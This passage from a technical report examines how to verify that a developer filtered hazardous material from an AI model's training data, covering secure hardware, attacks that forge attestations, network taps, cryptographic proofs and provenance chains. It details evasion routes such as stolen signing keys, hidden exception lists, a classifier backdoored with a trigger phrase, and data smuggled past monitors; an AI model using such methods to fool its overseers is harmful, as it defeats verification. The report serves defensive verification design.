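| 41 billion parameters, dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, dense, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the larger slowdown for 8-bit training. They recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode, but a developer who already trains in 8-bit would have to switch to 16-bit or accept that slowdown. Calculations inside each GPU ran at full speed, and the whole slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

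A 10 to 13% increase would add $10 million to $13 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. That is more than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for most versions of their sampled proofs, but the attestation would cover the entire run.

Confidential mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why training is slow, because detailed timings could leak protected data. A developer tuning a new training program would have to do much of that work with the mode off.

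The biggest gap in the evidence is the overhead of confidential training across many machines. Frontier runs use thousands of GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid measured one machine with eight. Normally, a GPU can send data straight to the network card. Confidential mode blocks this on current systems, so the data must pass through the main processor on each side. In most of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, far less than the links between GPUs. A new standard, TDISP, would bring network cards inside the protected boundary and restore the direct route, but it needs hardware and driver support that their system lacked. Until someone measures a large confidential run, 10 to 13% is better read as the overhead within each machine than as that of the whole run.

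### Checking older GPUs with a small trusted processor

Many data centres still use GPUs with no confidential mode, such as Nvidia's A100. The CPUs in these data centres often have a TEE, but it is too slow to train a large model alone. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead use the TEE to check the GPU's work. They designed the method for differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise to every update so that the model reveals little about any one person's data.

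The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and determines which examples go in each batch. The GPU calculates the gradient for the batch and commits to it. Once the GPU has committed, the TEE makes a secret random choice, with a 10% chance of recalculating the gradient from the same examples. It then adds the noise and updates the official weights. If a check fails, the TEE stops the run and issues no certificate.

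This resembles the random replay in Training Witnesses, with two improvements. Hardware protects the checking program, whereas Liu and Sharma relied on scrambling it. The TEE also applies every update itself and rejects any gradient above a fixed size, so a developer can't pass off a thousand small updates as one step.

Ge and colleagues also limit how far a dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance for rounding differences. The TEE keeps a running total of these differences and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit, so a developer who cheated by slightly less than the tolerance at every step would soon exceed it. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation in higher precision before accepting or rejecting it.

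Ge and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning small language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters. Checking 10% of the steps made training 4.4 to 14.9% slower, whereas running everything inside the TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long as using the GPU. The method is hard to scale because a TEE with 64 processor cores can barely keep up with one GPU. At a 10% checking rate, it spends 80 to 92% of the run repeating the GPU's work, and at 15%, the slowdown reached 30% for one model. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need something like 10,000 of these servers, or a much lower checking rate.

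Random checks also reintroduce the chance that a few forged steps go undetected. If the TEE checks 10% of steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 forged gradients, but a 65% chance with ten and a 10% chance with one. Ge and colleagues accept this risk because a few forged steps gained the developer little in their tests. When they used 50 forged gradients to push the protected model towards one trained without privacy noise, its score improved by less than one point on five of six tasks. This result is only weak reassurance about filtering, because the developer might want the model to learn a particular set of facts instead of improving its average score. Nobody seems to have tested how much hazardous biology a model could learn from 50 forged steps.

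## What if the developer controls the hardware that attests?

Chipmakers designed TEEs for cloud computing, where a customer rents a server and wants to keep its data private from the server's owner. Their interests are largely compatible, because a cloud company that broke into its customers' virtual machines would lose their business. So the TEE mainly has to stop a rogue employee or a hacker who has taken over the host's software.

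The developer that would gain from a false attestation quote about filtering often owns the machines, or rents them from a supplier that wants to keep it as a customer. Its own staff can open a server, and they can practise on spare machines first.

A developer attacking its own hardware also wants something different from an attacker who tries to read a cloud customer's data. It already has the corpus and the weights but lacks the secret key that the processor uses to sign quotes. With that key, it could sign a false quote for a filter threshold of 0.0105 when the filter ran at 0.5 or not at all.

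### Four failures in a year

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026; first disclosed in October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could extract a key behind Intel's attestations and use it to sign false quotes. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone who controlled a server's software and had brief physical access to the machine could use $159 worth of parts to make Intel TDX attest to the wrong program.

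The same month, *Mior* (2026) presented an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Whoever controls the host's software can use the attack to read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports, without physical access.

A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a connection meant for a genuine TEE could be diverted to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team also found that none of seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this.

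TEE.fail is especially damaging to a filtering claim because a key from one machine can sign quotes for work done on any other. A developer could buy a single server, take its key, and leave its training cluster untouched. The verifier's usual check for outdated firmware would not help, since the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU jobs with no protection, by presenting a report from someone else's computer. PAL\*M guards against borrowed GPU reports, but it relies on the trust domain's own evidence, which a developer with the key could forge.

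The Dresden result matters less for a signed record of a finished run, which a verifier can check without connecting to the machine. It would matter if the verifier had to send something confidential to a TEE in the developer's data centre.

### What the chipmakers answered

AMD and Intel do not claim that their TEEs withstand an owner who tampers with the machine. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said the company planned no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

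This position makes sense if the host is honest and guards its building. Chuang and colleagues point out that many people now use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, a purpose the hardware was never designed for. They cite some cryptocurrency networks that let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. A developer that attests to its own filtering is likewise asking a verifier to trust the hardware instead of the operator.

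De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. They argue that physical access is a realistic threat even in the cloud, because the attacker might be a technician, someone who tampers with parts before delivery, or a government that compels the operator to cooperate.

### Keeping the machines out of the developer's hands

The most direct remedy is to have a neutral operator run the attested jobs. The operator would have to control the host's software as well as the building, because an attack like Mior can be carried out remotely. This looks feasible for filtering. The Deep Ignorance filter ran for a day and a half on 80 GPUs, a job that many universities and cloud companies could host. A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs for months, and few organisations other than developers and their suppliers have that many. A neutral operator could therefore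 protect the second link, that the declared filter ran on the whole corpus, well before it could protect the third, that training used only the filter's output. An operator inside a rival state's borders would also be open to pressure from that state.

Proof of location is a weaker version of the same idea. Since TEE.fail, some cryptocurrency projects have begun to check that a TEE sits in a known cloud data centre, and some are drawing up lists of approved processors. A list would prevent a developer from using a key taken from a server bought elsewhere. It would also make it harder to pass off one machine as another, which SC Media says is possible because attestation focuses on a server's software rather than its location. But if the developer runs the data centre, knowing that the server is there offers little reassurance. The verifier also has to know that nobody tampered with an approved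 processor before it went on the list.

With tamper-evident enclosures, the developer could keep its machines, and anyone who opened an enclosure would leave a mark. The enclosures would have to reveal even brief tampering, since De Meulemeester and colleagues could install their device in minutes. Technicians would also still need to replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of enclosures, but list designing and manufacturing suitable ones as an open problem. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building protection against physical attacks into its silicon, though this appears to concern the company's Versal chips rather than its server processors.

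New chips could fix some of the flaws themselves. DDRop succeeded because current server TEEs do not guarantee freshness, so a processor cannot check whether a value in memory is the latest one written. Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers did guarantee freshness, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel dropped the guarantee to support a terabyte, and that providing freshness for that much memory needs more research. Switching on TDX's stronger integrity mode would not have been enough, because De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge an attestation with it on. Freshness alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which used a different weakness in the encryption.

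Even a perfect new design would take years to reach data centres. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs, about the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. The flaws described here are in CPUs, which are fewer and cheaper than GPUs, but a developer would still have to replace them throughout a cluster.

A verifier could also require several independent kinds of hardware to produce the same result. Running the filter three times would be affordable, but training the model three times would not, so for training the verifier could compare only samples of the run. Independence also depends on who holds the machines, because a developer with an Intel server and an AMD server in the same room can attack both.

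### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that rival states could run on each other's large-scale AI work. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to detect violations without the others.

| Layer | What it relies on | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | TEEs and related features | Some are common already, but with severe unsolved security problems |
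| Network taps | Devices that record data passing between chips or servers | Could be added to existing chips, but technical, logistical and security problems remain |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, plus repeats of sampled work | Could be added to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
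| Interviews | Inconsistencies between what staff members say | Simple and with precedents, but with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Has precedents, but with unclear effectiveness |

They expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. But they found a plausible approach to every obstacle they identified, and conclude that states could "eventually" use all six layers.

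The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people would have to keep the secret. Dozens of engineers might notice if a training run used a completely unfiltered corpus. But one or two people might be able to put 4,400 removed papers back into the annealing data without their colleagues seeing anything to report.

### Network taps with sealed records

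Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use network taps to support zero-knowledge proofs, but a verifier can also use the taps with ordinary recomputation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a design for two states that don't trust any of each other's chips.

1. Taps hash all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data or a way to reproduce it exactly.
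2. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to a small set of computers in the same data centre, which have no connection to the outside except a few controlled links.
3. These computers come from three separate supply chains. The developer trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
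4. If all three agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the developer cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright.

Both sides have to trust only parts that are simple enough to inspect, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that sends the same light to two places. These parts let the developer see everything that the verifier's devices transmit and confirm that they aren't leaking secrets. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a developer that disguises a violation has to evade detection by future tools as well.

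Cankaya mostly describes checks on a model's replies, but a sealed record would also work for checking a filtering claim. If taps surrounded the whole training cluster, every document would have to pass through one to reach the model, including any the developer hadn't declared. The Merkle trees described earlier, by contrast, contain only what the developer chooses to put in them.

The verifier would also need to know that the servers held no hidden papers before the taps were installed. Cankaya suggests filling their memory and disks with random data, so that there is no room for anything else, then testing that all of it is there. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the memory of a few hundred processors and hours for their disks.

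A developer could still encrypt the papers and send them in as part of a software file. The record would contain them, but the verifier would learn that something was wrong only by challenging that file or replaying a training step that used it. If only a few steps used the file, random replay would probably miss them, as before.

The developer might also send data past the taps, for example through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks that reducing hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That would severely limit a large secret AI service but still let someone smuggle in text. At four characters per token, the 4,400 restored papers come to about 35 megabytes, which would take a little over three days to send at one kilobit per second.

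Some of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the whole system, and training is harder to monitor than a model's replies because the taps must either enclose an entire training cluster or keep up with the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether taps can keep up with those links. Cankaya's design requirements are that states could deploy the system in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. He does not predict that the design will meet them.

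The taps themselves could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design, scan every device, and take apart a random sample.

### Accounting for all large-scale computing

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether there were other runs or what data they used. That may not matter to a customer who only wants to know how one model was trained, but it does if a state promises not to train *any* large model on hazardous data, or if a developer could secretly train a second model and deploy it in place of the first.

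Baker and colleagues propose auditing computation much as accountants audit money. States would declare their large data centres and what they used them for. The verifier would then check that the declared work was real, that it accounted for nearly all the computing in those data centres, and that there were no secret ones. A cheater will target the weakest of these checks, so the system is about as strong as that check.

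Sensors inside a known data centre would measure the chips' power use and perhaps their heat or electromagnetic signals. Hidden training would make the declared work appear to take too long or use too much power. Suppose 10,000 GPUs run for 100 days, a total of a million GPU-days, and the declared training accounts for 800,000 of them. The verifier would ask about the other 200,000. But if the estimate could be off by 5% of the total, a secret run of 50,000 GPU-days could go undetected.

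To look for secret data centres, the verifier would track a random sample of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. If many of the sampled chips were missing, someone might have assembled them in a secret data centre.

This kind of accounting could expose a second training run, but it is unlikely to expose a few added documents. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They explain that their methods would cover checking a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but might not cover checking a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing. In a run the size of DeepSeek-V4's, the restored papers would account for less than one part in three million of the computation, which is too little for any power meter to detect. Fine-tuning a finished model on the papers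 would also take too little computing to notice.

### Is the hardware good enough?

Chipmakers and cloud companies present TEEs as ready for serious use. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI work in its platform security report. Schneier (2025) describes the technology's failures in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but also calls it critical to modern cloud computing. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used TEEs to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

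Attestation works fairly well for commercial assurance, even when the developer controls the hardware. A careless developer won't break into its own processors by accident, so an attestation would reveal a crashed filter or the wrong data folder, provided that someone had reviewed the program. A developer that would cheat only if it were unlikely to get caught could buy the equipment cheaply, but it would also need skilled staff to commit fraud and stay silent about it for as long as the model is in use. A customer could reasonably accept the remaining risk of forgery, especially if the jobs ran on listed machines at an independent operator. The attestation would still be much stronger evidence than a paragraph in a safety report.

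For agreements between rival states, Cankaya doubts that the parties would trust commercial vendors to keep out foreign governments, "let alone their own". A government could order a chipmaker to hand over keys or alter a design. Researchers have also shown that a malicious change made during manufacturing can be nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

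He therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips that two rivals can both trust, and work on checks from outside the chip instead. Baker and colleagues agree that current security features are probably too weak, but think that states could start with other methods and improve the chips over a longer period. Taps and sensors give only indirect evidence of what a chip did, whereas a secure chip could record its own work directly, with the smallest margin of error of any layer.

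## Can a filter be proved to have run while the corpus and the criteria stay secret?

Even a verifier who trusts the hardware may not be allowed to see which documents the filter ran on or which criteria it used. Developers keep the corpus secret because it is commercially valuable and could expose them to copyright suits. They may also want to hide the criteria, because a published word list can point readers to hazardous topics.

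O'Brien and colleagues published their code and a random sample of 100 terms from the filter's word list, but withheld the documents that the filter removed. WMDP, the set of papers and test questions on which they built the filter, was released without a word list of its own.

### The statement to prove

Let $R$ be the raw corpus, $F$ the filtered corpus and $k$ the filter's secret settings: its word list, classifier weights and threshold. Write $f_k(d)=1$ if the filter keeps document $d$. The developer publishes the Merkle roots of $R$ and $F$ and a commitment to $k$, then proves two things about the hidden data:

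- *Nothing extra:* every $d \in F$ is also in $R$ and has $f_k(d)=1$.
- *Nothing missing:* every $d \in R$ with $f_k(d)=1$ is also in $F$.

"Nothing extra" matters for safety because, if it holds, the filtered corpus contains no document that the filter would have removed and none from outside the raw corpus.

The "nothing missing" part guards against the removal of other material. Without it, a developer could use a biosecurity filter as cover for deleting news stories that criticise the company, and every remaining document would still pass. Even with it, the verifier knows only that the removals followed the committed settings. A secret word list could include the names of the company's critics, so this part gives little protection until someone trustworthy has read the list.

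Real corpora also need rules about copies and replacements. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. An honest developer who did this could fail the "nothing extra" test unless the raw corpus included the pool of replacements. A developer who repeats some documents on purpose has to state in the declared filter how often they are repeated.

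### A zero-knowledge proof that runs the filter

The corpus audit described earlier can work without showing anyone the documents. For each document drawn by lottery from the filtered corpus, the developer proves the "nothing extra" property. For each document drawn from the raw corpus, the developer proves that it either fails the filter or appears in the filtered corpus, without revealing which.

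No published study seems to have done this for a text filter. The closest working example is in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024). Its system, ZkAudit, lets an outsider choose a function, and the developer proves the function's result on a committed dataset without revealing the data. In one test, ZkAudit proved that each of the 1,020 images in a training set was dissimilar to an image that a copyright holder wanted to protect. This cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. For a filter, the developer would instead prove that each document scored below a threshold. The system reveals a network's architecture, so the verifier would learn what kind of classifier the developer used but not its weights.

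These proofs usually run a whole-number version of the classifier, which can score documents slightly differently from the original. *ZKTorch* (2025), which describes a general tool for such proofs, reports that converting BERT, an older language model, lowered its score on a standard test from 90.9% to 90.1%. A document near the threshold could pass in one version and fail in the other. The developer can avoid this problem by filtering with the whole-number version and committing to that version.

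### What the proof would cost

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for running models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens. These times cover the models' main operations, not a complete proof. The classifier in the Deep Ignorance filter has only about 400 million parameters, which should shorten the proving time, but the average document in the main corpus is about 1,200 tokens long, which should lengthen it. A figure of 40 seconds per document is therefore reasonable for illustration.

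| Assumed proving time per document | 10,000 sampled documents | One billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 880 seconds | 102 machine-days | 28,000 machine-years |
| 40 seconds | 4.6 machine-days | 1,270 machine-years |
| 4 seconds | 11 machine-hours | 127 machine-years |
| 0.4 seconds | 67 machine-minutes | 13 machine-years |

All of these totals are estimates. The slowest row uses the time *ZKTorch* reports for running BERT on a single token, on a server without a GPU.

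At 40 seconds per document, sampling is already practical. If every document in a sample of 10,000 passes, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the filtered corpus should have been removed. Catching the developer who restored 4,400 papers would require a sample of 58,000, which would take 27 machine-days.

Smaller classifiers and faster proof systems would make it easier to prove that a filter ran on the whole corpus. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports proving a run of a language model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds for an older tool. But a classifier that small might miss more hazardous text than a larger one.

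The word list also reduces the work, because only 8.42% of the main corpus reaches the classifier. If each of those documents takes 40 seconds, the average proving time per document across the corpus falls to 3.4 seconds. But the developer would also have to prove the word-list result for every document. It can show that a phrase is not on a hidden list the same way it shows that a document is absent from a sorted Merkle tree. An average document contains perhaps 4,500 phrases of up to five words. Checking them all against 6,178 terms would take very roughly six seconds at the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

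The two stages together would take about ten seconds per document on average, or about 300 machine-years for a billion documents. At about $2 per processor-hour, the price implied by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates, that would cost $5 million to $6 million. The actual figure could be several times higher, because documents that reach the classifier are probably longer than average. Even so, a complete proof of filtering looks far closer to affordable than a complete proof of training.

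Proving that a filter ran still takes much more computation than running it. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that proving one block of a language model took 40.9 seconds, while recomputing it took 0.09 seconds. Checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, so a verifier with access to the inputs could check the result faster by repeating the calculation.

### Secure hardware and shared computation

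A TEE avoids most of this extra computation because it runs the classifier normally. The Deep Ignorance filter used about 21 milliseconds of GPU time per document, nearly 2,000 times less than a 40-second proof. A TEE could therefore check every document and attest to both parts of the statement. The filtering job described earlier already loads the word list, weights and threshold as inputs, so reviewers could publish the program without revealing what it filters out. Salting the hashes of those inputs would keep the criteria secret.

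The third option is secure multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read. The developer splits each number into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. Working with remainders after division by 17, it could split the number 5 into 14 and 8, because 14 + 8 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5. A share by itself reveals nothing about the number. The servers can add two hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Neural networks need so many multiplications that this communication becomes the main overhead.

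In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) used two servers to prove facts about a hidden training set, such as the share of women in it. Checking that share took only about 10 megabytes of traffic. They also had the servers train the model, so that the developer could not present one dataset for the check and use another for training. Training networks with a few small layers this way took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic.

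The developer and the verifier could not simply act as the two servers. Less demanding protocols assume that everyone follows the rules, and the yes-or-no result is also split into two shares, so a developer that expected to fail could flip its own share and turn a "no" into a "yes". Duddu and colleagues therefore give the work to two independent companies and assume that they neither cheat nor share data with each other. Other protocols withstand cheating but need even more traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way could take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in cloud fees. Running a classifier would take much less, but nobody seems to have measured how much for a filter of this size.

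| Method | Documents it could cover | What the verifier trusts | Can the verifier add secret inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A sample now, perhaps all later | Cryptography | No, the developer has to know every input |
| TEE | All | The chipmaker and whoever holds the machine | Yes |
| Shared computation | Probably a small sample | That the servers don't collude | Yes |

### Proving a share of the corpus

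A developer could also prove a statistic about the corpus instead of a result for each document. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer can promise that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the documents. The developer puts this promise in a list of claims and adds the list's hash to the commitment that fixes the corpus. It then runs the classifier on random documents inside a zero-knowledge proof.

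The design uses Hoeffding's inequality to get from the sample to the whole corpus. If the classifier flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sampled documents, the true share is, with 95% confidence, below

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

If the classifier flags none of 10,000 sampled documents, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the share it would flag in the whole corpus, while the $3/n$ rule gives 0.03%. Hoeffding's limit is looser because the inequality has to hold for any share, including those far from zero. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million documents with Hoeffding's inequality but 3,000 with the $3/n$ rule, so a claim about hazardous text should use the $3/n$ rule.

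The list of claims can also include a hash of the developer's own filter. Akgül and colleagues similarly include preprocessing in their dataset commitment. A hash identifies the filter the developer declared but doesn't prove that it ran.

Duddu and colleagues also tried to read a dataset's statistics from the finished model. They trained 1,000 small models on data with known shares of, for example, women, then trained a classifier to recognise the share from the weights in a model's first layer. On census data, the classifier made no errors when distinguishing models whose training data included no women from those whose data included at least 10%. But a verifier checking a filter may need to distinguish a dataset with no hazardous data from one with 0.005%.

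Similar proofs exist for how a developer trained a model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a proof that the training of a hidden decision tree met fairness constraints.

### A secret filter might do nothing

Every method so far can produce a valid proof even for a worthless filter. If the developer commits to a threshold that no document can exceed, the two-stage filter leaves the corpus unchanged, and both parts of the statement are still true. Publishing the share of documents removed would not help much, because a filter that deleted 8% of the corpus at random would give the same figure as a real filter that removed 8%.

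As a partial check, the developer could filter with its own secret criteria, then prove that a public classifier flags almost nothing in the remaining data. But anyone can use a public classifier to search for hazardous text, or to reword a document until the classifier no longer flags it.

### A filter from a regulator

A regulator could write the filter and sign a commitment to it, and the developer would then prove that it used the signed version. Chantasantitam and colleagues give a similar role to a trusted authority, which supplies reference values that the verifier compares with the hashes in an attestation. If the regulator published the hash of its filter as a reference value, customers could check, without learning the criteria, that a developer had used the filter.

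This rules out an empty filter if the regulator is competent, but the criteria would not stay secret from the developer. The developer has to know the filter to produce a zero-knowledge proof. With a TEE, the regulator could encrypt the filter so that only the attested program could read it, but the developer would still have the corpus from before and after filtering and could compare the two. The word list in Deep Ignorance flagged about 34.5 million documents in the main corpus, which would be plenty to train an imitation of the filter.

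Rival states would also have to agree on whose filter to use. Neither is likely to let the other decide, through a secret program, what its companies may train on.

### Secret test documents

The verifier could instead supply hazardous documents to test the developer's filter. Liang and colleagues designed a method for testing language models that could serve as a template. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a filter, the developer would prove how many test documents it caught. If it caught 294 out of 300, the verifier could be 95% confident that it catches at least 96% of similar documents.

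In that protocol the developer sees the tests, so the verifier can use each test document only once and may be giving the developer dangerous material. A TEE run by a neutral operator or shared computation could keep both the filter and the tests secret. Either would have to check that the filter matched the commitment and release only the number of test documents the filter caught.

A filter can pass such a test and still have a deliberate gap. Its settings might include an exception list with the hashes of 4,400 papers that the developer wants to keep. The filter would still catch the verifier's own documents, because they would not be on the list. A public format for the settings that doesn't allow exceptions would prevent this. But the developer could hide a similar gap in the classifier's weights, for example by training the classifier to give a low score to any document that contains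 a certain odd phrase. This would resemble the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models.

### Cleared reviewers

Reviewers with security clearance could inspect the filter on the developer's premises and sign a commitment to the settings they saw. A proof or attestation would then show that the developer filtered the corpus with those settings. The reviewers would not need to see the corpus.

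A word list is easy to inspect. One person could read all 6,178 terms in under nine hours, at five seconds per term. Reading a classifier's weights would reveal very little, but reviewers could retrain it from the labelled examples. Training the classifier in Deep Ignorance took about one five-thousandth of the computation needed to train one of the language models. Reviewers could read only a sample of the 198,184 examples, so they might miss a few doctored ones.

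Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that developers and users can often find a reviewer they both trust. The reviewer would need access to trade secrets, deep expertise in machine learning, and strong security. These requirements are serious obstacles to reviewing a whole corpus and training run, but a filter is much less to review. Large companies already let financial auditors see confidential records, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the average cost of such an audit at $13 million for an S&P 500 company.

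This looks like the most practical of the three answers for a commercial claim, especially if the reviewers also run secret tests. It is harder between rival states, because one side would have to reveal its list of hazardous terms to the other side's experts.

### What repeated tests would leak

Every answer about a hidden filter reveals something about it. Suppose a filter removes any document that contains two terms from its word list, and an outsider can submit text and learn whether it was removed. Once the outsider knows one term, they can test any other word in a single query by pairing it with that term. Recovering the whole list would take at least 54,000 yes-or-no answers on average if its 6,178 terms came from a million plausible phrases. But someone who wants to slip hazardous text into the next corpus doesn't need the whole list, because they can keep rewording the text until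 it passes.

Reporting only totals leaks much less information than reporting individual results. The number caught out of 300 reveals at most about eight bits, and a pass or fail result reveals at most one. But if a verifier repeats a test with one document swapped, a change in the total can reveal whether the filter caught that document. The agreement should therefore limit the number of tests and require a new set of documents each time. These rules would also stop a developer from adjusting a failed filter until it passed the same test.

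Questions about the corpus need limits too. ZkAudit can prove the result of any function, including one that outputs the training data, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer might refuse such a request. Repeated narrower questions can also reveal what the corpus contains. A newspaper could work out which of its articles the developer had used by repeatedly asking how many documents contained a given sentence. The two sides should therefore agree on a short list of permitted functions before the first audit.

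Even the time a proof takes can reveal information about a document, because proofs take longer for longer documents and for those that reach the classifier. The developer can hide these differences by combining the results for the whole sample into a single proof.

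## How is the model in use tied to the run that was verified?

A verified pretraining run ends with one set of weights, which has one hash. By the time the public can use the model, the developer has usually trained it further and converted it to another format, so the hash no longer matches. The developer could also serve a different model under the same name. So the fourth link, that the model in use came from the verified training, needs separate evidence.

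### Where hazardous text can come back

Suppose a developer has flawless proof that it pretrained a model on a filtered corpus. It then takes the model through six more stages.

1. *Mid-training.* The developer continues training on a smaller mixture of papers, textbooks and worked problems, like the annealing data in Deep Ignorance. If the filter ran only on the web crawl, removed virology papers can easily return here.
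2. *Fine-tuning.* The model learns to follow instructions from example questions and answers. People write some of these, and other models write many of the rest.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model writes answers and a grader scores them. An unfiltered model acting as the grader could reward correct virology and so teach it. If the model can search the web during training, the pages it finds can also shape what it learns.
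4. *Merging.* The developer averages the model's weights with those of another model. No documents enter at this stage, but the other model's weights carry whatever it learned.
5. *Compression.* The developer rounds the weights to fewer bits (quantization), or trains a smaller model to imitate this one (distillation). Distillation needs training text, which may not have gone through the filter.
6. *Serving.* The server can load a small add-on, such as a pair of LoRA matrices, on top of unchanged weights. It can also send some requests to another model.

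Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, is easy to overlook because it did not exist when the filter ran. A model trained on unfiltered data might explain a removed paper's method in an informal answer to a student's question. The developer can run the declared filter on such text too, but a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers might miss the explanation.

*Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) presents a test for whether a model was fine-tuned on original prompts or on prompts that another model rewrote, which are one kind of synthetic data. An auditor fine-tunes copies of the base model on a known mix of the two. A classifier learns how each kind affects the copies' token probabilities, then judges which kind the tested model trained on. The result does not identify the model that did the rewriting or show whether that model's training data was filtered, so a verifier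 needs a record from the developer.

### A chain of records

At each stage, the developer can produce a signed record that ties the new weights to the old ones. If stage $i$ uses data $D_i$ and code and settings $c_i$ to turn weights $W_{i-1}$ into $W_i$, its record is

$$r_i = \text{Sign}\big(H(W_{i-1}),\; H(D_i),\; H(c_i),\; H(W_i),\; H(r_{i-1})\big)$$

The verifier starts with the model in use and works backwards. Suppose the model's hash begins e4. The compression record lists e4 as its output and 91 as its input, and the reinforcement-learning record lists 91 as its output and 5c as its input. The verifier continues until it reaches the weights from the verified pretraining run. If someone fine-tuned the model on virology papers between two stages without recording it, the next record would have an input that no earlier record lists as an output.

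A merged model has two parents, so the verifier has to follow both chains. Teacher and grader models also influence the weights, so the records should name them too. A workable rule might require chains for the models that the developer used, and require the declared filter to run on all synthetic text. Developers could not meet a rule that required a clean chain for every model that produced any of the training text, because web pages already contain text from unknown models.

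The strength of a signed record as evidence depends on who holds the key. A record signed by a TEE is evidence that a reviewed program did the work, while one the developer signs with its own key is only a precise account of what the developer says it did.

Atlas, the Intel design by Spoczynski and colleagues described earlier, checks the chain before each stage begins. A verification service confirms who signed an input's record, compares the input's hash with the expected value and examines the hardware's evidence. It then traces earlier stages as far back as the verifier's policy requires. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half in preliminary tests.

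No common standard for such chains seems to exist yet. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on gaps in the verification of quantized models, cites an August 2026 draft standard that would cover everything from training data to a model's replies. One person submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, and it is not on the group's standards track.

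### What a model signature says

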